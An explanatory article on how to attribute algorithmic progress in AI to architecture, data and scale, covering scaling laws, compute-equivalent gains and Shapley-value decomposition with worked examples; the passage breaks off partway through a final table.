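# Dividing algorithmic progress in AI among architecture, data and scale: Shapley values and counterfactual attribution

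## What it means to divide algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, one widely quoted estimate is that better methods reduced this computation by a factor of about 22,000 in roughly a decade.

A figure like that combines the effects of many changes. Over those years researchers switched from other neural networks to the transformer, cleaned the text that models learn from, adjusted many details of training, and ran the resulting models on far larger computers. Dividing algorithmic progress means assigning each of these changes a share of the total. Published estimates of the transformer's share range from about a fifth to nearly three quarters, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up the division.

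### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large model has billions. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimizer then changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

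Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for transformers. Each training token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations. Chinchilla, a model described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

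The usual measure of performance is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not trained on. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss (here, 4), for which lower is also better.

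The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable and most sentences could continue in several ways. The part of the loss above this floor is the reducible loss, and it is the only part that better methods or more compute can remove. A scaling law describes how it shrinks:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, E the floor, C the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to a series of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for small transformers. With 10^16 FLOP, these values give a reducible loss (L − E) of 2.80 and a total loss of 4.70. The total falls to 4.16 with 10^17 FLOP and 3.73 with 10^18. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the remaining reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly 1,700 times as much compute.

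Because the curve is so flat, a modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. On the same fit, a change of method that cut reducible loss by a fifth would lower loss as much as an elevenfold increase in compute.

Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line with slope −α. The slope can differ between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. The floor also depends on the text and how the tokenizer splits it. Hoffmann and colleagues, working with a different dataset, fitted 1.69, while Gundlach and colleagues have 1.9. Losses on different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, which is a problem when the dataset is one of the things that improved.

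A second version of the law separates the size of the model from the amount of training. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote it as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with its own constants. The middle term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for a finite amount of training. The single-variable law above assumes that the developer splits compute sensibly between the two, but developers had not always done so. Gopher, an earlier model, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed it across a wide range of tests. Both were transformers, so a better split of compute improved performance without a new architecture.

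### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Improvements in AI come in many units: points of accuracy on a mathematics test, units of loss, percentages of correct answers. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting all of them into training compute. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model the old way with compute C and measure its performance.
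2. Measure the performance of a model that has the improvement and the same compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to match the improved model.
4. Take the ratio C′/C, the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose method A follows the fitted law above and reaches a loss of 4.16 with 10^17 FLOP, while method B always needs half as much compute as A to reach the same loss, in this case 5 × 10^16 FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain of B over A is 2. With the full 10^17 FLOP, B performs as A would with 2 × 10^17 and reaches a loss of about 4.02, so the twofold gain in efficiency lowers the loss by only about 0.14. B's effective compute is then 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which is its physical training compute multiplied by its compute-equivalent gain over the baseline, A.

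Effective compute combines algorithmic improvements and increases in physical compute into a single measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a forecast of rapid AI development, applies it to the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Physical compute rose about 10,000-fold. Algorithmic improvement, at an assumed threefold a year over four years, contributed another factor of about 80, so effective compute rose about 800,000-fold.

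Davidson and colleagues point out that a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything while many improvements help with one kind of task. If the gain changes with scale, it also has to be written as a function of compute rather than as a single number.

### LSTMs and transformers

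Before 2017 the standard language model was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It is a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. Learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The state at each token depends on the state at the previous one, so the computer has to process the tokens one after another. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the time for a training pass grows in proportion to the length of the text. Adding processors does not remove the need to wait for each step to finish before starting the next.

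*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which does away with the running state. Each position draws directly on other positions through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on how well the positions' contents match. In a language model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The complete training text is known in advance, so the computer can process all positions within a layer at once. The number of sequential steps per layer therefore stays constant, whereas in a recurrent layer it grows with the length of the text. However, attention compares every pair of positions, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the length.

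Parallel training saves time but does not by itself reduce the number of operations. Compute-equivalent gain counts operations, so it excludes the time the transformer saves and the benefit of making very large training runs practical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, acknowledge that their estimate of the transformer's gain could be too low for this reason.

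### The 22,000-fold headline

The same paper is the source of the 22,000-fold figure. From a statistical model of more than 200 published language-model results, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. They then "naively" extended that rate over 2014 to 2023, starting in 2014 because the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute dates from that year. Gundlach and colleagues, among others, later quoted the figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset.

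The difference in dates matters. At one halving every eight months, a factor of 22,000 takes about 9.6 years, and eleven full years would give more than 90,000. The uncertainty in the rate matters much more. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, so the factor over 9.6 years could be anywhere from around 300 to nearly nine million.

No one observed a 22,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues report that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and they found no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern innovation could match a much larger one. The 22,000-fold figure is best read as a rate of improvement compounded over a period. It covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, not later stages such as the reinforcement learning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

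### What a share requires

A statement such as "the transformer accounts for 20% of algorithmic progress" has a definite meaning only once its author has specified the total being divided, a list of contributors, a division rule and a reference point.

The total to be divided might be the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency or the growth of effective compute. Ho and colleagues put that growth at about 22 billion-fold since 2014, multiplying the efficiency gain by a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute. Larger computers contribute to the 22 billion-fold growth, but the 22,000-fold gain is supposed to exclude them.

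Sources also differ in which contributors to progress they list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) instead separates scale, progress shared across the industry, and advantages particular to a company or a model. It finds that scale is the main contributor among the best-performing models, while shared progress and company-specific techniques matter much more for the smallest models that reach a given score.

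Dividing algorithmic progress requires a rule because improvements interact. For example, two changes might each halve the required compute when adopted alone, but together cut it only to a third. Whichever change comes first has a gain of 2, and the other has a gain of 1.5. The measurements don't determine which change should get the larger figure. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages over the possible orders. Other rules pick one order or ignore the effect of order.

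The reference point is the older method used as the baseline and the amount of compute at which methods are compared. Compute matters because a change that does little for a small model may greatly improve a large one.

These choices can produce very different answers. Ho and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 7 for the transformer, out of a total of roughly 20,000. Because gains multiply, they compared logarithms and got a share of about 20%. Gundlach and colleagues also compared logarithms, but they extrapolated a gain of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers, out of a total of 3,360, and got 72%. Their total excludes gains from better data, which Ho and colleagues' total includes.

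Algorithmic progress can be divided among three groups of factors. The first is the model recipe, which includes the architecture, the optimizer, and training settings such as the split between parameters and tokens that distinguished Chinchilla from Gopher. The second is data. The third is scale, which can contribute to measured algorithmic progress even when the measure is meant to exclude it, if some efficiency gains appear only in large training runs.

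In practice, "algorithmic progress" usually means whatever improvement compute does not explain. Researchers account for the number of parameters and training tokens, then attribute the remaining improvement to algorithms. Adding more text raises the token count and so counts as compute, but improving the text changes neither number, so any resulting gain is counted as algorithmic. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of data. A 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research institute, prefers the term "software progress" because most of the measured gain might come from data quality. The essay concedes that the numbers may not add up, so the case for "most" is only suggestive, but the objection to the name "algorithmic progress" holds even if better data supplied only a modest part of the gain.

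### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of AI often extrapolate past efficiency gains, and whether that is reasonable depends on where the gains came from. If they came from many small discoveries that work at any scale, they could continue without more compute, and smaller developers could copy them cheaply. If they came mainly from a few changes that help only in large training runs, then limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, would slow algorithmic progress too, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. The source of the gains also affects whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off rapid self-improvement without much more hardware. Epoch AI's essay suggests that a need for larger training runs might slow that process, but perhaps by less if better data is the main source of progress.

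Some developers now want to base safety commitments on loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed the measure as a shared standard. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve and a discussion of the drawbacks of limits based on loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), analysed OpenAI's figures and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A plot of loss against date cannot separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better data or a better recipe. That distinction matters for a cap on compute, which would restrain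 larger runs far more directly than improvements in data or recipe.

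## Choosing the quantity to divide

Anyone dividing progress among architecture, data and scale must first choose how to express the total, because the shares depend on that choice. The same improvement can be expressed as a fall in loss (or a rise in accuracy), a fall in the logarithm of the reducible loss, or a multiplier on training compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^16 FLOP, then adopts a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and then trains again with ten times the compute. The scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers gives these results:

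| Quantity | Start | Better method | Better method and larger run | Method's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 110.2 | 64.2 | 41.5 | 67% |
| Loss | 4.70 | 4.16 | 3.73 | 55% |
| Natural log of reducible loss | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Effective compute (FLOP), divided by logarithms | 10^16 | 10^17 | 10^18 | 50% |

The method and the larger run each multiplied effective compute by ten. The method gets more credit in the first two rows only because it came first, when a tenfold gain reduced loss more. If the larger run had come first, the method would have accounted for 33% of the fall in perplexity and 45% of the fall in loss.

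Whether there is any interaction to assign depends on the unit. Either change alone lowers the loss by 0.54, but the two together lower it by 0.98, less than the sum of 1.08. In the logarithm of the loss, the separate effects add up exactly.

The last two rows agree because, under a single power law, the fall in log reducible loss is α times the logarithm of the compute multiplier, and α cancels out of the shares. This no longer holds when methods have different slopes. Calculating log reducible loss also requires an estimate of the floor, and published estimates for broadly similar web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0. If a model's loss falls from 2.3 to 2.1, its reducible loss halves with a floor of 1.9 but drops by only a third with a floor of 1.7.

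Accuracy has a similar problem near its ceiling. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. The first rise removes nearly all of the remaining errors, while the second removes fewer than half. One remedy is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The choice does not always matter much. When Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used log-odds to repeat their division of progress in image classification, the share attributed to algorithms changed by less than two percentage points in every comparison.

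### Log shares

Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so ordinary division does not work on them. Take a 100-fold gain made of two tenfold gains. "10 out of 100" would give each a share of 10% and leave 80% unassigned. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition: in base 10, the total is 2 and each part is 1, so each has a log share of one half. In general:

log share = log(gain) / log(total gain)

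The base of the logarithm does not affect the shares. Ho and colleagues estimated that effective compute grew 22 billion-fold, and the formula attributes 58% of that growth to the million-fold rise in physical compute and 42% to the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

Log shares are more naturally read as shares of time than as percentage changes in compute. The transformer's 20% share in the same study corresponds to a sevenfold gain. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a gain of that size takes about 22 months, and Ho and colleagues accordingly equate the transformer with nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Removing the transformer would shrink a 20,000-fold total gain to about 2,900-fold, so every training run would need seven times as much compute, not 20% more.

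### Performance thresholds

A compute multiplier compares the compute two methods need to reach the same performance, so someone has to choose the performance level. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, chose that of AlexNet, the network whose 2012 results on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs greatly increased interest in neural networks. They trained open-source versions of later image classifiers and recorded the point in training at which each first matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the share of images for which the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in each pass through the data and by the number of passes.

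By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, equivalent to efficiency doubling every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient model measured, needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as much computation per pass.

Small choices affected this figure. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. But a much harder target gave nearly the same rate. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a later network with 92.9% top-5 accuracy, fell tenfold in four years, halving every 17 months.

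Erdil and Besiroglu tested a wider range of targets, using top-1 accuracy, for which only the model's first guess counts:

| Target accuracy | Halving time of required compute (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The estimated halving time hardly changes for thresholds between 60% and 80%, but it falls to 0.67 months at 88%, just above the roughly 87% that the best recent models had reached without additional training data. A halving time that short would mean that required compute fell about 250,000-fold in a year, so it reflects the measure more than the pace of research.

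Hard targets make algorithms look more important because an old method may never reach them. Suppose an old method's loss can approach 2.5 but never reach it, and that the remaining gap closes at the same slope as in the fitted transformer law. Moving the target from 2.7 to 2.6 halves the gap and multiplies the compute the old method needs by about 1,700. At a target of 2.5, no amount of compute is enough for the old method, while the new method may need only modestly more than before. Almost all of the improvement then counts as algorithmic. With an easy target, extra compute soon lets the old method reach it, so algorithms look less important.

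For language models too, the measured gain depends on the performance threshold. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Historical data are noisier. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched three earlier ones, and got halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. Gopher was the hardest to match, but GPT-2 gave the shortest halving time.

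*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. Across ten bands of the score, the annual reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with no steady rise toward harder bands. Each band held only 6 to 12 models, so much of the spread is probably noise. The paper gives an example of how such comparisons can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 5^12-fold gain per year if naively treated as a monthly trend.

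Another approach is to fit one statistical model to results at every level. Erdil and Besiroglu used this approach to estimate that required compute halves every nine months. Epoch AI notes in its summary that their 95% confidence interval, 4 to 25 months, includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Anson Ho (2024) observes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that such a fit in effect averages over thresholds. It also needs a lot of good data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

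### Forward and backward gains

Ho's post also separates two measures of progress that people often conflate. For progress from 2020 to 2024, the forward gain is how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance. The backward gain is how much less compute the 2024 methods need to match 2020 performance.

Two invented curves show how these can differ. Both methods have a reducible loss of 5 at 10^12 FLOP. From there, the old method's loss falls with a slope of 0.06 and the new method's with a slope of 0.09.

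| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10^16 | 2.88 | 2.18 |
| 10^18 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| 10^21 | 1.44 | 0.77 |

With 10^18 FLOP, the new method reaches 1.44. The old method needs 10^21 FLOP to match that, so the forward gain is 1,000. With 10^18 FLOP, the old method reaches 2.18. The new method needs only 10^16 FLOP to match that, so the backward gain is 100.

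On a chart with logarithmic axes, both curves are straight lines and each gain is the horizontal distance between them. The forward gain measures that distance at the new method's loss and the backward gain at the old method's. Here the lines spread apart as loss falls, so the forward gain is larger. If the lines were parallel, the two gains would be equal.

Published definitions of the gain differ in direction. The four-step procedure of Davidson and colleagues estimates what the old method would need to match the new one, which is a forward gain. Gundlach and colleagues define their gain function by the compute the new method needs to match the old one, which is a backward gain. The slopes they fitted for LSTMs and transformers differ, so the choice of direction affects the transformer's measured gain.

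Hernandez and Brown's work involves both backward and forward gains. Their 44-fold result is a backward gain, since it concerns the compute needed to reproduce AlexNet's performance. They also estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, multiplying a 300,000-fold rise in physical compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They defined effective compute by imagining 2012 models scaled up to 2018 capabilities, which requires a forward gain, but the 25-fold figure is a backward gain because it came from matching AlexNet.

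They thought 25 was probably too low, partly because it leaves out the compute that new methods save when a system does something for the first time. They suggested, for example, that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute. Nobody ran that experiment, so no backward comparison can include the saving.

### The measure of performance

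Ho and colleagues used perplexity on three fixed collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Researchers have reported results on these collections for many years, so old and new models can be compared. Perplexity also converts directly into the loss that scaling laws describe.

Perplexity depends on context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may be 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. They did not control for context length, and they note that evaluations with more than 1,000 tokens of context might show a larger gain from the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both of their architectures on sequences of 128 tokens, so their comparison may understate the transformer's advantage.

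The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and has an average loss of 3.0, while another splits it into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 3.6. The second model has a higher average loss but a lower total loss on the passage, 3,600 against 3,900. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. It seems to have had little effect in Ho and colleagues' data, since models tested on the same text mostly used similar vocabularies. Adding a term for vocabulary size changed their estimated halving time only from 8.4 to 8.0 months.

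Benchmarks of mathematics, coding or general knowledge are closer to what people want from a model. But each covers a narrow range of difficulty, and many saturate within a year or two. The combined capability score of Ho, Denain and colleagues gets around these limits by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the ability of each model, but it reduces ability to a single number. Claude models, for example, did better than their scores predicted on a coding benchmark, and some did worse on one that uses images. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore favour different innovations.

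Benchmarks can also capture gains from post-training, the later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was probably the largest single leap in AI performance of recent years, and that no one has a clean function relating its gain to training compute. A factor's share of pretraining progress should therefore not be treated as its share of AI progress overall.

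Counting FLOP leaves out other benefits, whichever performance measure is used. Gundlach and colleagues list changes that make training more stable but save little computation. They also list FlashAttention, which computes attention faster and with less energy but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The cost of running a finished model is another separate quantity. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which produce long chains of working before they answer, was equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute, but these models cost much more to run.

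Measuring progress in dollars can give yet another total. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in a public competition cut the cost of training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Better algorithms, cheaper cloud computing and better use of hardware all contributed to the reduction.

### The case for each total

The fall in loss is the quantity closest to the data, because an analyst comparing two existing models can observe both losses. A compute multiplier usually requires an estimate of how one method would have performed with an amount of compute it was never run with. The improvement at fixed compute is also the relevant quantity for a developer who cannot buy more chips, and for anyone asking how far AI could improve through software alone.

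Log reducible loss is better suited to comparisons across a wide range of performance, because a 20% cut in reducible loss always changes it by the same amount. This is an advantage only when the irreducible loss is well known and the models' losses are not too close to it.

The compute multiplier can be compared across image classifiers and language models, and it combines directly with growth in hardware and spending. Forecasting models such as *GATE* (2025), which simulates the economic effects of AI automation, therefore use effective compute, though *GATE* describes this measure as a simplification.

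The drawback of dividing compute savings rather than capability gains is greater sensitivity to the slope of the performance curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that slope from three families of Llama models. Depending on the family, the annual gain in capability at fixed compute ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 points, while the annual saving in compute ranged from 4-fold to 20-fold.

The multiplier may also change with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the findings of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence against a constant multiplier, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a steeper scaling law implies a multiplier that rises with compute. The remedy is to keep the multiplier as the unit and state the level of compute or performance and the direction of the comparison.

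The compute multiplier has become the usual quantity to divide when estimating the transformer's share. The estimates of 20% and 72% both use it, so the gap between them must come from something other than the choice of quantity.

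## Rules for dividing a joint gain among contributors

Even on a logarithmic scale, separate gains may not add up to the joint gain. When they don't, each change's share depends on the rule for dividing the total, and a hypothetical example with three changes shows how much.

A developer replaces an old training method with one that has a new architecture (A), better data (D) and a new optimization procedure (O). Researchers train a model with every combination of the three changes and measure how much compute each combination saves at a fixed level of performance:

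| Changes | Compute-equivalent gain | Doublings of compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| O | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 8 | 3 |
| A and O | 32 | 5 |
| D and O | 8 | 3 |
| A, D and O | 64 | 6 |

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the gain, so the full saving of six doublings is a factor of 64.

An interaction is a joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains. A saves two doublings alone and O saves one, but together they save five, so their interaction is +2. This could happen if the new architecture were hard to train with the old optimizer. A and D save two doublings each but only three together, an interaction of −1, perhaps because both correct some of the same errors. D and O do not interact. The separate gains add up to 5 and the interactions add a net 1, so the total is 6.

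### Four rules

The marginal contribution of a change is what it adds to a given set of other changes. A adds two doublings to the old method but four to a method that already includes O. There are six orders in which the developer could have made the changes, and each gives its own set of marginal contributions:

| Order | A | D | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, O | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, O, D | 2 | 1 | 3 |
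| D, A, O | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D, O, A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| O, A, D | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| O, D, A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 6, but A's contribution runs from 1 to 4, or from 17% to 67% of the total.

One rule follows the historical order. If the developer adopted the data first, then the architecture, then the optimizer, the third row gives the credits. The first-in rule credits each change with what it saves when added on its own to the old method. Leave-one-out credits each change with what it saves when added last, which is also what the developer would lose by removing it from the finished method.

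A contributor's Shapley value is the gain it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could join. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to value each player's position in a cooperative game, where groups of players can win more together than apart. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

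| Rule | A | D | O | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical order (D, A, O) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| First-in | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |

The rules differ only in how they treat the interactions. First-in ignores them, so its credits fall short of the total by 1. Leave-one-out counts each interaction twice, so its credits exceed the total by 1. For example, removing either A or O loses their whole joint bonus, so both are credited with all of it. Historical order gives the whole interaction to whichever partner arrived later. The Shapley value splits each interaction in half, so A's credit is 2, plus half of the +2 it shares with O, minus half of the 1 it loses to its overlap with D.

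In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) derive the same equal split algebraically for an outcome that includes the product of two variables. They also work through the case without interactions, where every order gives the same answer. Without interactions, the savings in the example would be 4 for A and D, 3 for A and O, 3 for D and O, and 5 for all three. A would then add two doublings whatever was already in place, and all four rules would credit A with 2, D with 2 and O with 1. Any disagreement among the rules therefore comes from interaction, and if the interactions are small, the choice of rule has little effect on the credits.

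Leave-one-out can divide credit very badly when interactions are large. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a group that produces nothing unless every member takes part. Each member's leave-one-out credit is then the entire output, so three members' credits add up to 300% of the total.

Substitutes cause the opposite problem. In one of Shapley's examples, a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose one trader has a left glove and two traders have a right glove each. Leave-one-out credits the left glove with the whole dollar and the right gloves with nothing, since either right glove could replace the other, even though there would be no pair without a right glove. The Shapley values are about 67 cents for the left glove and 17 cents for each right glove. Two data filters that remove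 the same bad text are like the right gloves, because dropping one doesn't hurt the model but dropping both may hurt it a lot.

An analyst could rescale the leave-one-out credits to add up to 100%, which in the example gives A and O 43% each and D 14%. But the rescaled credits no longer measure how much of the gain would be lost by removing each contributor. Rescaling also doesn't help if the only contributors are two perfect substitutes, because both credits are zero.

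### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Listing every order soon becomes impractical, since ten contributors have more than 3.6 million. The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same contributors come before contributor i:

φ_i = Σ_S [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φ_i is the credit for i, n is the number of contributors, and v(S) is the saving from a set of changes S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set, and s is the number of changes in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Of the n! orders, there are s! ways to arrange the changes before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

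For A, the weights are 1/3 for joining the old method, 1/6 for joining D, 1/6 for joining O, and 1/3 for joining both:

A = (1/3 × 2) + (1/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/3 × 3) = 2.5

The case for this particular average rests on a uniqueness theorem. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, a survey of the field, lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total.
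- Symmetry: contributors that play identical roles get equal credit.
- Null player: a contributor that never adds anything gets no credit.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each contributor's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

Shapley's 1953 paper used only three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, the first combined efficiency with the null-player condition by requiring that any group responsible for the whole result divide all of it among its members.

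Each of the other rules fails one of the four axioms. First-in and leave-one-out credits do not generally add up to the total. Historical order fails symmetry because, if two changes were perfect substitutes, the earlier one would get all the credit.

Additivity is the least obvious requirement. It implies that if researchers measure savings on two benchmarks and average the two tables, the credits from the averaged table equal the average of the two sets of credits. The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. Hart reports that in 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with the condition that a contributor's credit depend only on its own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry.

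A and O split their interaction equally because the Shapley value assumes symmetry, and nothing in the measurements shows that they should. If one of them took ten years to discover and the other an afternoon, an unequal split might seem fairer. Game theorists have studied weighted Shapley values, which drop symmetry and allow unequal splits.

The axioms also do not determine the unit in which the gain is measured. In the example, applying the Shapley formula to raw multipliers instead of doublings raises O's share of the gain from 33% to 39% and lowers D's from 25% to 21%.

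Hart and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell showed that the Shapley value is a leave-one-out rule applied to a table adjusted so that the credits add up. They give every combination a score, called its potential, starting from zero for the empty set. A combination's score falls by some amount when each member is removed on its own, and these amounts must add up to the combination's actual saving. Only one set of scores meets this condition. In the example, the scores are 2 for A, 2 for D, 1 for O, 3.5 for A and D, 4 for A and O, 3 for D and O, and 5.5 for all three. Removing A from the full set lowers the score from 5.5 to 3, so A's Shapley value is 2.5. The same subtraction gives 1.5 for D and 2 for O.

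### Matching the rule to the question

A developer who wants to know how much more compute training would need if they gave up the new architecture now should use leave-one-out. In the example, the loss is three doublings, so each training run would need eight times the compute. A's Shapley value of 2.5 doublings would suggest a factor of only 5.7. The Shapley value is an average for sharing credit, and no single experiment would reproduce it because A doesn't add exactly 2.5 doublings in any order.

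Leave-one-out credits apply to one removal at a time. Removing both A and O would leave only the two doublings from better data, so we would lose four doublings, although their separate credits add up to six.

First-in credits suit someone who still uses the old method and can make only one change. For that person, A and D are equally good choices and O is the worst. After adopting A, however, the same person would gain three doublings from O and only one from D, so a ranking based on first-in credits is a poor guide to the second change.

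Historical order credits each innovation with what it added when it arrived. If D came first, A added only one doubling at the time, although removing it today would lose three. The two figures differ because O arrived after A and made it more valuable. The rule gives O all the credit for that increase, including the part that would have been impossible without A. It also requires a known order, which is often missing in the history of AI. An idea may appear in a paper years before anyone uses it in a large training run, and over a decade architecture, data and optimization all improve repeatedly, so none of them comes first.

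The Shapley value is best suited to this last situation, where the aim is to share a total among contributors and there is no reason to prefer one order over another. Erdil and Besiroglu chose it for this reason in their study of image classifiers. In their model, the credit for later methods, more data or more compute depends on the order in which the analyst updates them, so they averaged over the six possible orders.

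Economists had already faced this problem when explaining inequality and other outcomes with several interacting causes. Shorrocks (2013) proposed the Shapley value as a common framework for such decompositions in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*. Audoly and colleagues consider it underused, but also commend a study of retirement savings that divided the total in one order and then reported the results for several others. Publishing the range is useful even when the Shapley value is the headline figure, because a reader can see from "2.5, with a range from 1 to 4" how much of A's credit depends on the averaging.

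### Dependence on the list of contributors

The Shapley value also depends on how finely the analyst divides the contributors. Suppose O turns out to consist of two changes, a new way of rescaling signals inside the network and a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The higher rate makes training unstable without the rescaling, and the rescaling saves nothing without the higher rate. The technology and the measured savings are the same as before, but there are now four contributors:

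| List | A | D | O in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| O as one contributor | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| O as two halves | 2.17 | 1.5 | 2.33 |

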